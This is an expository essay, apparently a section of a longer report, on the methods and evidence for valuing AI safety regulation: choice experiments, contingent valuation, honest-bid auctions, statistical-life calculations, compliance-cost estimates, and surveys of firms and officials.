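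### Algorithms to ban and principles to prefer

An older experiment offered more concrete choices. Ehret (2022), *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, analysed 2019 responses from 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. Each person saw five pairs of algorithms and had to choose which one in each pair the law should prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven features, including data collection, discrimination, how easy they were to understand, and two economic effects (the risk of unemployment for people like the respondent, and new jobs).

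A high risk of unemployment made people 7 to 15 percentage points more likely to ban an algorithm, depending on the country, and new jobs made them 7 to 14 points less likely to. Reactions to ethical problems varied more between countries. Collecting data without consent raised the chance of a ban by 22 points in Germany and 14 in Britain, but had no clear effect in Chile.

Ehret then predicted how people would treat whole algorithms, and found that bad ethical features vastly outweighed economic benefits. The comparison is unequal because the ethically worst algorithm had four bad features, while the economic case included two benefits. Individually, the features look more balanced. In Britain, lack of consent raised the chance of a ban by 14 percentage points and discrimination raised it by 10, while a high risk of unemployment raised it by 11 and new jobs lowered it by 14. The predictions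 also add up the separate effects, so they would miss interactions, such as people objecting to discrimination much more when nobody can understand the algorithm.

Ehret's forced-choice design required respondents to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, even if they would have allowed both or banned both. The results therefore show which algorithms people would ban first, but not how many they would ban.

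In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine that an AI system was treating them, assessing their loan application or teaching them. In each of 11 rounds, they chose between two systems, each designed with four of 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness and avoiding harm. The researchers estimated a coefficient for each principle using the logit formula, with the least popular, solidarity, set at zero. Privacy had the highest coefficient, at 0.23, followed by fairness at 0.18 and transparency at 0.16.

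A coefficient of 0.23 is small. If two systems differ only in that one has privacy and the other has solidarity, the formula predicts that 56% of people will choose the one with privacy. But the coefficient is an average across groups that answered very differently. Carroll and colleagues found four such groups when they sorted people by their pattern of choices.

| Group | Share of people | Coefficient for privacy | Coefficient for avoiding harm |
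|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.67 | 2.08 |

In the privacy-centric group, the same choice between privacy and solidarity would go 83% to 17%. In the largest group it would split about evenly, and the only principle that clearly mattered was that somebody should be responsible for the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to take care of the rest. Some of them may have clicked at random, which would also push every coefficient towards zero. Repeating one of the questions later in the survey, with the two systems swapped, would help to distinguish trust from random clicking.

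The same difficulty affects the comparison between countries. Coefficients for Chinese respondents were lower than average for most principles, including privacy (0.08, against 0.37 in Australia). Chinese respondents may care less about these principles, or their answers may contain more noise. They also came from a different survey company. Including a price or delay would have helped, since dividing the other coefficients by its coefficient removes the effect of noise, but the experiment had neither. The analysis also had no interaction terms between principles, although Carroll and colleagues note that transparency and privacy can conflict. Their data could probably support a preliminary estimate of these interactions, since random assignment should have placed any given pair of principles together in about 2,000 of the 18,238 systems that people saw.

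### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary specific safety measures for advanced AI, such as audits, incident reports and capability thresholds, together with a burden. The nearest design is *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (Gibbons, 2025), a registered study in which 2,211 British adults would choose between computer programs that help social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The registration contains no results.

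The programs differ in their safeguards, including whether the public can understand how they work and whether they make a preliminary decision or only a recommendation. They also differ in accuracy. Respondents read that, without a program, social workers handle 80 of every 100 cases correctly, miss 10 children at risk and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. A program can reduce each kind of mistake by 0 to 10 cases. Gibbons plans to calculate how much accuracy people would give up for each safeguard. A finding that people would accept two more missed children in every 100 cases for a transparent program, for example, would be uncomfortable but useful to a rule-maker.

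The same design would work for advanced AI with little change. Audits, thresholds and incident reports could replace the social-care safeguards, and weeks of delay or lost capability could replace accuracy. Gibbons's planned analysis also allows for correlated preferences, where people who like one safeguard tend to like another. As with the experts' lists of ten measures, such a correlation is not the same as an interaction between safeguards.

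### How a design can hide an interaction

When researchers show only a selection of the possible packages, they usually choose an *orthogonal* one, in which every level of one feature appears equally often with every level of another. Brauner explains that this lets them estimate each feature's effect independently of the others. Interactions between features can still bias the estimates.

Suppose the regulator who valued audits alone at 3, thresholds alone at 1 and both together at 10 also considers a whistleblower law, which is worth nothing to her whatever else is in force. The three yes-or-no measures make eight packages, but the researcher shows her only the four marked below. This selection is orthogonal because each on-off combination of any two measures occurs exactly once among the four packages.

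| Package | Shown to her | Her true value | Value if measures simply add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblower law | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| Audits | Yes | 3 | 6 |
| Thresholds | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Whistleblower law and audits | No | 3 | 9 |
| Whistleblower law and thresholds | No | 1 | 7 |
| Audits and thresholds | No | 10 | 10 |
| All three | Yes | 10 | 13 |

The last column comes from an additive analysis that gives the whistleblower law a value of 3, audits 6 and thresholds 4. Its values for the four packages she saw are all exactly 3 too high. Because choices depend only on the differences between packages, both columns predict the same choices, and further questions about these four packages could not show which is correct. The researcher would report, wrongly on both counts, that she values the whistleblower law at 3 and that her values add up perfectly.

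The error arises because the whistleblower law is in the package with both of the other measures and the package with neither, while the two packages without the law each have exactly one. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the law with the interaction between audits and thresholds. Here the comparison gives (0 + 10) ÷ 2 − (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3, which is half the interaction of 6 but is attributed to the law.

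With three measures, the remedy is to show all eight packages, as Lundgren and Tallberg did. Australia's six duties make 64 packages, but a well-chosen half of them is enough to estimate the effect of each duty and the interaction within each of the 15 pairs, as long as interactions among four or more duties are negligible. A selection of eight packages would mix the effect of each duty with interactions between pairs of others. Anyone reading a choice experiment on AI rules should therefore check which packages respondents saw before accepting that the effects of the measures are additive.

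### Why interactions need large samples

Interactions are hard to measure precisely even when the design shows every combination. Suppose people judge packages split equally among four types: audits and reports, audits only, reports only, and neither. Researchers estimate the average effect of audits by comparing the half of the packages that include audits with the half that don't. The interaction is the difference between the effect of audits when reports are present and their effect when reports are absent. Each of those two effects is estimated from only half the data, and the errors in both add to the error in the difference.

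The *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, shows the result. If σ is the spread of individual answers, then

standard error of an average effect = 2σ ÷ √n,

standard error of an interaction = 4σ ÷ √n.

In forced choices, the outcome's standard deviation σ is about 0.5. With 10,000 packages, the standard error is one percentage point for the average effect and two points for the interaction. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes 40,000 packages. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, detecting it with the same statistical power takes 16 times as many packages as detecting the average effect.

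Gibbons calculated that detecting an average effect of 3 points would take 2,211 people, and detecting one of 2 points would take 4,904. By the same reasoning, detecting an interaction of 3 points between two yes-or-no features would take roughly 8,800 people, and one of 1.5 points about 35,000. Lundgren and Tallberg analysed 256,302 proposals, and the standard errors of their interactions were still 0.7 to 0.8 points, compared with less than 0.5 for the average effects. The ratio is a little under the two implied by the formula, probably because they showed proposals in pairs and each person made nine choices. Ehret had fewer than 200 people per country on average, far too few to detect any but a huge interaction.

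Some interactions between safety measures may be large, however. The regulator values audits at 3 without thresholds and 9 with them, so the interaction is 6, as large as the average effect of audits. An experiment with four times the usual sample would detect it. Testing only the few pairs that engineers expect to interact also reduces false positives. If none of 15 pairs interacted, testing them all at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 0.75 false positives on average.

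The choice of scale can create an interaction or remove one, as with the two filters. Suppose audits and incident reports each add 2 to V, with no interaction, and the rival package has neither. The chance of choosing the package rises from 50% to 88% with one measure and to 98% with both. On the percentage scale, the second measure adds only 10 points where the first added 38, so the two look like strong substitutes, but the gain shrinks only because the chance cannot exceed 100%. Lundgren and Tallberg's effects are small enough that this matters little. In a study where people feel strongly about audits, the researcher should also test for interactions in the logit formula, and can then use the burden feature to express any that remain in weeks or dollars.

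A larger sample can't help if people disagree about how two measures work together. If half the public thinks audits make incident reports more useful and the other half thinks audits make them redundant, the average interaction may be close to zero. The researcher would then report that the measures are additive, even though almost nobody sees them that way. Sorting respondents into groups, as Carroll and colleagues did, could reveal the split if the analysis includes the interaction and each person answers enough questions about the pair.

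## Putting a money value on safety

Choice experiments infer an amount of money from many small choices. Economists can also, more directly, calculate what safety should be worth from figures they already have, or ask people the most they would pay for it. The best-known money values for AI safety are calculations, made without asking anyone about AI.

### Values that economists calculate

Governments already put a price on lowering the risk of death. The *value of a statistical life* is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together avoid one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. American agencies use figures of about that size to assess safety rules.

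In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies a value of $10 million per life to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's American GDP per person (about $85,000), but it would protect all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Jones suggests that if the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income a year on reducing it could be appropriate. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

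How much to spend also depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, such as a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

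These recommendations look too high on the paper's own figures. In the main case, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which reduce risk the most, would each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The model appears to count ten years of spending as if it were one. The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the model, though, so it can be used to test any plan. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points.

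In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026, first circulated in 2025) also calculate how much of humanity's consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up to be safe. (The title uses a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. The calculation assumes that AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. Consumption would then be eight times today's level after about seven years, so giving up 87.5% would leave people with as much as they have now. Growiec and Prettner warn that values based on personal risks may not carry over to extinction, because people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction.

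Both calculations give the same value to a given reduction in risk, whichever measure achieves it. An audit and a ban that each lowered everyone's chance of death by 0.1 percentage points would both be worth $10,000 per person. But when researchers ask people directly, their answers also depend on the measure.

### Asking people what they would pay

In a *contingent valuation* survey, the researcher describes a change, such as a new safety rule, says how people would pay for it, and asks for the most they would pay. The value is "contingent" on the scenario described. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) used the method to study road safety in Sweden in *The value of safety or the value of the good?* In December 2021 they sent a survey to 20,067 members of a web panel and got 2,667 complete answers. Each person valued four of eight measures to protect cyclists and pedestrians.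 Everyone would pay for some measures through a tax, and people would buy the others for themselves.

The survey told respondents how much a measure would cut the risk and what that meant in numbers of accidents. Halving the risk, for example, would reduce serious accidents in a city of 10,000 people from 20 a year to 10. Respondents then chose a monthly amount from a card running from 0 to more than 100 kronor (a krona is worth roughly ten US cents). These are the results for measures that would halve the risk.

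| Measure | How people would pay | Average, kronor a month | Share who would pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lights on bicycles, helmets or clothes | Own purchase | 18.8 | 20% |
| Studded tyres or shoes | Own purchase | 18.4 | 26% |
| Separate lanes for cyclists and pedestrians | Tax | 13.0 | 32% |
| Better lighting on paths | Tax | 12.9 | 23% |
| Sensors that warn drivers at junctions | Tax | 12.3 | 31% |
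| Anti-slip treatment of paths | Tax | 11.8 | 29% |
| Phone app that warns cars | Tax | 10.8 | 38% |
| Phone app that warns cars | Own purchase | 7.9 | 54% |

Every measure in the table removes the same amount of risk, but people would pay more than twice as much for lights as for an app they had to buy. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues suggest that people doubted whether unfamiliar technology would work as promised. People also valued the app more when it was a public service, perhaps because they trusted the authorities more than a company. That difference disappeared when the researchers left out people who had bid zero for reasons such as thinking taxes were already too high.

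Almost every AI safety measure is unfamiliar to the public, so a survey might record low values even for good ones. The Swedish result also casts doubt on borrowing the $10 million figure. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues point out that many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from studies of private goods such as airbags, but governments use these estimates to judge public projects. They also cite earlier research in which people would pay more to avoid dying of cancer than of other causes. Nobody knows whether people would pay more or less to avoid dying in an attack planned with an AI system.

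### An auction that rewards honest bids

A respondent who never has to pay the amount they state has little reason to think hard about it. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a rule that gives people a reason to state what something is really worth to them.

1. The participant bids the most she would pay.
2. A computer draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing.

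Her bid decides whether she buys, but it has no effect on the price. Suppose that access to an independently tested chatbot is worth $8 to her, and that the price can be anything from $0 to $15. If she bids $11, the extra $3 matters only when the price falls between $8 and $11, and then she pays more than the chatbot is worth to her. If she bids $5, she misses bargains at prices between $5 and $8. For a true value v and a bid b, her expected gain is

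(v × b − b² ÷ 2) ÷ 15,

which is highest when b = v. Bidding $8 gives her an average gain of $2.13, while bidding $5 or $11 gives her $1.83.

Recent AI studies have used this rule mostly to value products. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants paid from a fixed sum of real money for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. They bid $0.43 more for a model fine-tuned on their own past preferences than for the generic one, but the subscriptions were hypothetical, so participants lost no money by bidding carelessly. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) gave participants a $15 bonus to bid for premium access to the model whose writing they liked best. The paper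 cautions that these bids, too, are hypothetical or only weakly tied to real money.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a study of privacy labels, comes closer to valuing a safety measure, and it uses the rule with real payoffs. In a simulated shopping game, 610 participants could take a standard basket worth 20 coins or share personal data with an AI system for a basket worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. Sharing carried a risk of a leak that would cost them 30 coins later. They then bid for a label that would guarantee a leak-free system in a second round.

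The label could be worth at most 15 coins, because anyone who feared a leak could take the standard basket and lose only the difference of 15. Yet people who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will overpay for certainty about privacy. But bids could run from 0 to 30, so participants may simply have chosen a number near the middle. Bids were also similar in a version of the game where a random surcharge replaced the leak, so much of the demand may have been unrelated to privacy. Participants who learned that their data had leaked then raised their bids by about three to four coins, while those hit by the random surcharge hardly changed theirs, which is better evidence of concern about privacy.

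The rule works only if the researcher can deliver what people bid for. A laboratory can sell one person a privacy label or access to a tested chatbot, but not a law requiring audits, so contingent valuation of laws has to rely on hypothetical payments.

### Paying the same for more safety

If people value a safety measure for the risk it removes, they should pay more for a larger reduction. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues tested this by telling half of their respondents that each measure would cut the risk by 50% and the other half that the cut would be 10%. The two groups gave almost the same values, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

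When people would pay the same amount for a large reduction in accidents as for a small one, their answers can't give a reliable price per accident. Suppose that each of a city's 10,000 inhabitants would pay 12 kronor a month for either reduction, or 1.44 million kronor a year in total. If the larger reduction prevents ten serious accidents a year, the price is 144,000 kronor per accident. If the smaller one prevents two, the price is 720,000 kronor. A regulator who wanted to justify an expensive rule could get the higher price just by asking about the smaller reduction.

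The method has several possible defences. Each Swedish respondent saw only one size of reduction and had nothing to compare it with. Someone who valued both sizes would probably pay more for the larger one, though perhaps only because she noticed what the researcher was testing. People also find small probabilities hard to grasp, which is why the survey translated them into accidents. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues suggest that people may value the measure itself more than the reduction in risk. A cyclist may want well-lit paths because she feels comfortable on them, and a voter may want AI companies audited because she thinks powerful companies should answer to somebody.

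Under that last explanation, the answers would be legitimate preferences, but a rule-maker still couldn't use them to decide how strict an audit should be. A survey on AI measures should therefore vary the size of the reduction and report whether the answers change. If they don't, the survey's money values give at best a rough ranking of the measures.

### Hypothetical money

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues took three precautions against this. They reminded respondents of the tendency before the questions, a technique called *cheap talk*. They also asked respondents how certain they were of their answers, on a ten-point scale, and whether they expected the survey to influence which safety measures Sweden adopted.

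People who were more certain of their answers gave lower values, which suggests that some of the higher ones were rough guesses. Dropping the uncertain answers did not change the comparisons between measures. People who expected the survey to have an effect gave values about 8 kronor higher than others. They may have taken the questions more seriously, or they may have exaggerated to get the measures adopted. Because everyone saw the reminder, the survey can't measure how much exaggeration it prevented.

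Exaggeration distorts comparisons between measures less than it distorts their dollar values. If everyone doubles every answer, the lights are still valued at more than twice as much as the app. But a rule-maker who weighs the doubled values against each measure's burden in dollars would approve measures that cost almost twice what people would actually pay.

### The adding-up problem

Even honest and precise answers can mislead when researchers value measures one at a time. Hoehn and Randall (1985), in *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, describe a practice that had become common in American government, in which separate teams valued each part of a policy in isolation and officials added up the results. They argue that this is generally invalid and most often overstates the benefits of the whole programme. They cite a study of freight regulation in which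 the method misstated the net effect by 300 to 400 percent. The consequence, as the title of their 1989 article states, is that *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test*.

Adding up separate answers can overstate what someone would pay in total, even if no measure makes another more or less effective. For example, a hypothetical citizen has $1,000 to spare and would always give up a tenth of what she has left for one more safety measure. If she were asked about each of Australia's six proposed duties separately, she would offer $100 each time, or $600 in total. If she were asked about them in sequence, after paying for the earlier ones, she would offer $100, then $90, then $81, and so on, for a total of $469. For a list of 27 measures, her separate answers would add up to $2,700, which is more than the $1,000 she has.

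If each of the six duties cost her $95, each would pass a test on its own, because she would pay $100 for it. But all six together would cost her $570 and be worth only $469 to her. She would want just one, because after paying for the first she would offer about $90 for the second.

Hoehn and Randall identify two valid methods. A researcher can ask about the whole package at once, or in sequence, telling respondents each time which measures are already in place. For measures A, B and C, a sequence gives

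v(A) + [v(A and B) − v(A)] + [v(A, B and C) − v(A and B)] = v(A, B and C).

The middle terms cancel, so the total is right in any order, even when the measures are complements. The regulator who valued audits alone at 3, thresholds alone at 1 and both at 10 would give 3 and then 7 if asked about audits first, or 1 and then 9 if asked about thresholds first. Both orders total 10, but the value of each measure depends on its place in the sequence, so ranking the measures by these answers would be a mistake.

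In the Swedish survey's statistical model, the value of the junction sensors falls from about 17 kronor a month when the question comes first to 11.5 when it comes second, 9 when third and 7 when fourth. If four measures were all as popular as the sensors, adding up the answers given when each was asked about first would give 68 kronor a month, while adding up one person's answers to all four in order would give about 45.

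It is unclear which total is closer to the truth. Respondents may have treated each new tax or purchase as an addition to the earlier ones, as in a valid sequence, or they may have grown tired of offering money. The main results held when Andersson Järnberg and colleagues repeated their comparisons using only first answers. This supports the ranking of the measures but does not establish their combined value.

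The calculated values have the same problem when officials apply them to one measure at a time. Suppose that AI carries a 1% risk of death, all of it from dangerous requests, and that removing this risk is worth $100,000 per person. The two overlapping filters from the earlier example stop 90% and 80% of such requests, so valued separately they would be worth $90,000 and $80,000. The total is $170,000, although removing the entire risk is worth only $100,000.

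## What developers and regulators say and do

AI developers and the officials who regulate them are harder to question than the 2,667 respondents to the Swedish survey of road safety. There are few of them, and the figures that matter are often secret. The people who know those figures also gain or lose by what they report, whereas no respondent to the Swedish survey could expect a single answer to decide whether a city lit its paths.

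### Reasons to misreport

Gibbons calculates that a choice experiment can need more than 2,000 people. Anthropic's proposed federal law would cover far fewer companies than that. A researcher could question all of them but couldn't easily keep their answers anonymous. If eight companies take part and one reports that a month's delay would cost it $2 billion, its rivals can probably guess which company it is and that it is about to release something important.

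Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Suppose a government adopts any audit rule that is worth more to the public than it costs developers. A proposed rule is worth $50 million and would cost the only company it covers $40 million. If the company reports a cost of $60 million, the government drops the rule, the company saves $40 million, and the public loses a $50 million benefit. The government could cut every reported cost by a third, which would turn the $60 million back into $40 million. But it would then count an honest report of $40 million as only about $27 million, so honest companies would face more rules than dishonest ones and would soon learn to exaggerate too.

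An agency has the opposite incentive, to overstate the benefits of its measures, because it gains staff and powers when legislators believe that those measures prevent a lot of harm. If it claims that a rule worth $30 million is worth $50 million, the government may adopt the rule even if it costs more than $30 million.

These biases are hard to correct because they don't always run in the expected direction. A $10 million audit is a small expense for a company with $5 billion in revenue but could ruin a start-up, so the larger company may readily call it affordable. The honest-bid auction doesn't help correct these biases, because a government can't sell a law to one company at a random price.

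### Managers who read about a law

Researchers can weaken the incentive to exaggerate by not asking about the burden at all. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, gave more than a thousand American managers in healthcare, transport and retail a short text about AI and then asked about their business plans. Some managers, chosen at random, read about one of four kinds of regulation:

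- a general law, based on the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large firms assess their own AI systems;
- rules from the agency responsible for their industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare;
- existing law that already applies to AI, such as liability for negligence;
- a data privacy law, based on California's.

The control group read about bias, safety and the need to explain AI decisions, but not about regulation. Managers then estimated how many of their business processes, from 0 to "10 or more", would adopt AI in the following year.

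The general law lowered that number by about 16%. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a later account of the experiment, gives the average as 3.4 processes, so the fall was about half a process per firm. All four texts reduced planned adoption and made managers rate AI safety as more important. Managers who read about the general law also moved about three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget into planning strategy, mostly from training staff and buying AI products.

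Each manager saw only one text, so those who wanted to make regulation look harmful couldn't tell what the other groups were answering. But a drop in the number of processes using AI is ambiguous. The count falls by one whether a manager drops a dangerous use because she has started to think about accidents, as a regulator would want, or drops a harmless use to avoid paperwork, which is a burden.

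Two findings suggest that much of the effect came from worry rather than the cost of complying. Managers planned to use less AI even after reading about existing law, which added no new duties. The drop was also larger at firms with revenue below $10 million, although the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered only firms with at least $50 million in yearly receipts or data on more than a million consumers. Small firms may have misunderstood who the law would cover or expected its coverage to expand.

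Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues published the final version of the study as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2024). It measures intentions, not conduct, a limitation acknowledged in the Brookings account. The managers also mostly buy AI rather than build it, so their answers provide little evidence of what an audit or a capability threshold would cost a frontier developer.

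### The questionnaire on the EU code

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI, invited comments on the first draft of the code of practice until 28 November 2024. The response form, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), was open to model providers, companies that build on their models, rights holders, civil society groups, academics and representatives of member states. Each organisation could submit one response. Respondents had to give their names, but the office promised to keep their answers confidential. Confidentiality lets companies describe their costs more freely, but it also prevents rivals and critics from challenging inflated claims.

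The form covered about 80 measures and sub-measures, and respondents could skip any of them. For each one, they chose between four answers:

1. The measure should be removed in its entirety.
2. It should be substantially edited or clarified.
3. It should be lightly edited or clarified.
4. It is close to where it needs to be.

The scale can't distinguish people who want a measure strengthened from people who want it weakened. A campaigner who thinks independent assessment should be much stricter and a developer who wants most of it gone would both choose the second answer. Their reasons would appear only in the text boxes, which were limited to 500 characters for most of the safety measures. The four answers are useful for finding clauses that need redrafting, which was presumably their purpose, but counting them would measure support poorly.

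The questions about burden were better, though few. Model providers had to name which of 15 transparency topics, such as energy consumption or the testing process, would cost the most to comply with. They also had to mark which topics they already published, which they already documented for business purposes, and which they preferred to keep private. Together, these answers help check the claimed cost. If a provider names the testing process as the most costly topic but already documents it internally and doesn't want it published, its burden is mainly the loss of secrecy, which a regulator could reduce by receiving the documents in confidence. If the provider has no such documents, the burden is staff time, and confidentiality wouldn't help.

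None of the questions required respondents to make a trade-off. The AI Office asked which safety and security measures were "disproportionately burdensome" and which were "essential", so a developer could call every measure burdensome and a campaigner could call them all essential. The office would have learned more by asking about two measures together, such as whether providers would accept independent assessment before release (Measure 17) in return for shorter safety reports (Measure 13).

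Respondents rated the draft as a whole on a five-point scale from "dissatisfied" to "highly satisfied", and could describe in their own words how measures 6 to 22 would affect providers' safety work. The form also mentioned one overlap between burdens, since the drafters planned to combine some documentation duties. But the rating didn't compare the draft with any alternative. A company might be "slightly dissatisfied" with the code and still much prefer it to whatever the AI Office would impose without one.

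### What 505 organisations told the Commission

The same problem affects the consultation that preceded the AI Act. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyses responses that the Commission collected between February and June 2020. It covers 505 of the 1,216 contributions, all from identifiable organisations based in the EU, about 40% of them businesses. Respondents rated the importance of six possible mandatory requirements from 1 to 5. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety rules.

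| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the others and less supportive of requirements, but their ratings were still well above the middle of the scale. Technology businesses rated the requirements about as highly as other businesses did (4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance).

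The average of 4.5 across all organisations leaves little room for any of them to show a stronger preference. Each organisation's score is a plain average of its six ratings, so it weights the requirements equally and lets high ratings offset low ones. A company that rated five requirements 5 and liability rules 1 would score 4.33, above the average for businesses, even if it would oppose any law containing those liability rules. One trade association warned in its written comments that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation". Tallberg and colleagues also analysed the requirements one at a time, which shows such objections more clearly but can't show whether a single requirement would make a company oppose the whole law.

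Businesses lobbied despite the high ratings. In June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer regulation than the European Parliament had just voted for. They may not have changed their minds, because someone can think human oversight "very important" and still want the mildest version of it. The organisations that took part were volunteers, and Tallberg and colleagues don't generalise beyond them.

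### Estimates of the cost of compliance

A regulator who doesn't trust companies' answers can look for independent cost estimates, but those for AI rules are old or rest on weak assumptions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, three years before the EU adopted it. The paper also cites a cost of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

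The 17% and €400,000 figures agree only for a system costing about €2.4 million. For a €1 billion model, 17% would be €170 million, or 425 times €400,000. Costs such as documentation and audits probably don't rise in proportion to the price of the computing power used to train a model, so the percentage is a bad guide to the burden on the largest developers.

Later evidence should come from companies that have already complied. Researchers would have to compare these companies' actual spending with the forecasts, excluding tests and paperwork they would have done anyway. Such evidence seems scarce, since a 2026 paper still relies on a forecast from 2021.

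American estimates have similar weaknesses. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* examines an official assessment of new Californian rules on cybersecurity and automated decisions, which economists prepared for the state before the rules took effect. Another posting of the article calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author had three chatbots play compliance officers and estimate the hours of work the rules would require. Their figures were much higher than the official ones, and the author concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs. The chatbots may equally have overestimated, since they learned from texts in which companies complain about regulation and had never done the work.

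Companies have also produced estimates through trade groups. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the Computer & Communications Industry Association's claim that overriding state AI laws would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so 94% of the figure depends on the association's forecast of how companies would respond. The managers' experiment gives some reason to doubt that forecast, because even a reminder of existing law lowered planned adoption. Managers might also hold back under the single national standard that the association wants.

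### Surveys of officials

Officials outnumber frontier developers but rarely answer surveys. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a survey sent to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021. It received 129 responses from 44 states, a rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

When asked to choose between two statements, 73% of the legislators agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 27% that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Only 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, so at least 28% saw a major concern but didn't back this measure. Some may have thought it too weak, and others too burdensome. The parties differed more over the form of regulation, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans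 preferring formal government rules to looser oversight.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022, which show how legislators responded to opposition. An Idaho bill on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After objections, the sponsor dropped that requirement but kept the duty to open the software to public inspection, and the bill passed with bipartisan support. A 2019 Illinois law, which also had bipartisan support, required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. A group of Republicans voted against a 2021 proposal that some of these employers also report applicants' race, although the proposal had no enforcement provisions.

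During the Illinois debates, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notification alone might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. If she was right, notification could be harmful on its own but still valuable alongside reporting. A survey that asked only about notification would have missed this objection.

Officials' views can also change quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Values that the legislators stated in early 2022 may therefore have been out of date a year later.

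Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether each policy would be beneficial, without mentioning its cost. Most officials thought that stricter data privacy (80%), rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%) and audits of AI used in hiring (52%) would be beneficial. Only a universal basic income met strong opposition. It was rejected by 58%, perhaps because its expense is obvious from its name. Just over half of the officials (52%) felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI.

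A poll of congressional aides asked who should regulate AI, but not what the rules should be. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% wanted "a reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation, 37% wanted federal regulation only, and 3% each chose the states alone or presidential orders. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported the result in February and put the number of aides at about 12,000. HillFaith doesn't give the number who responded, and calling only one option "reasonable" probably raised its share. The poll couldn't distinguish aides who would never give up state laws from those who would trade them for strong federal rules, since both would choose the combination.

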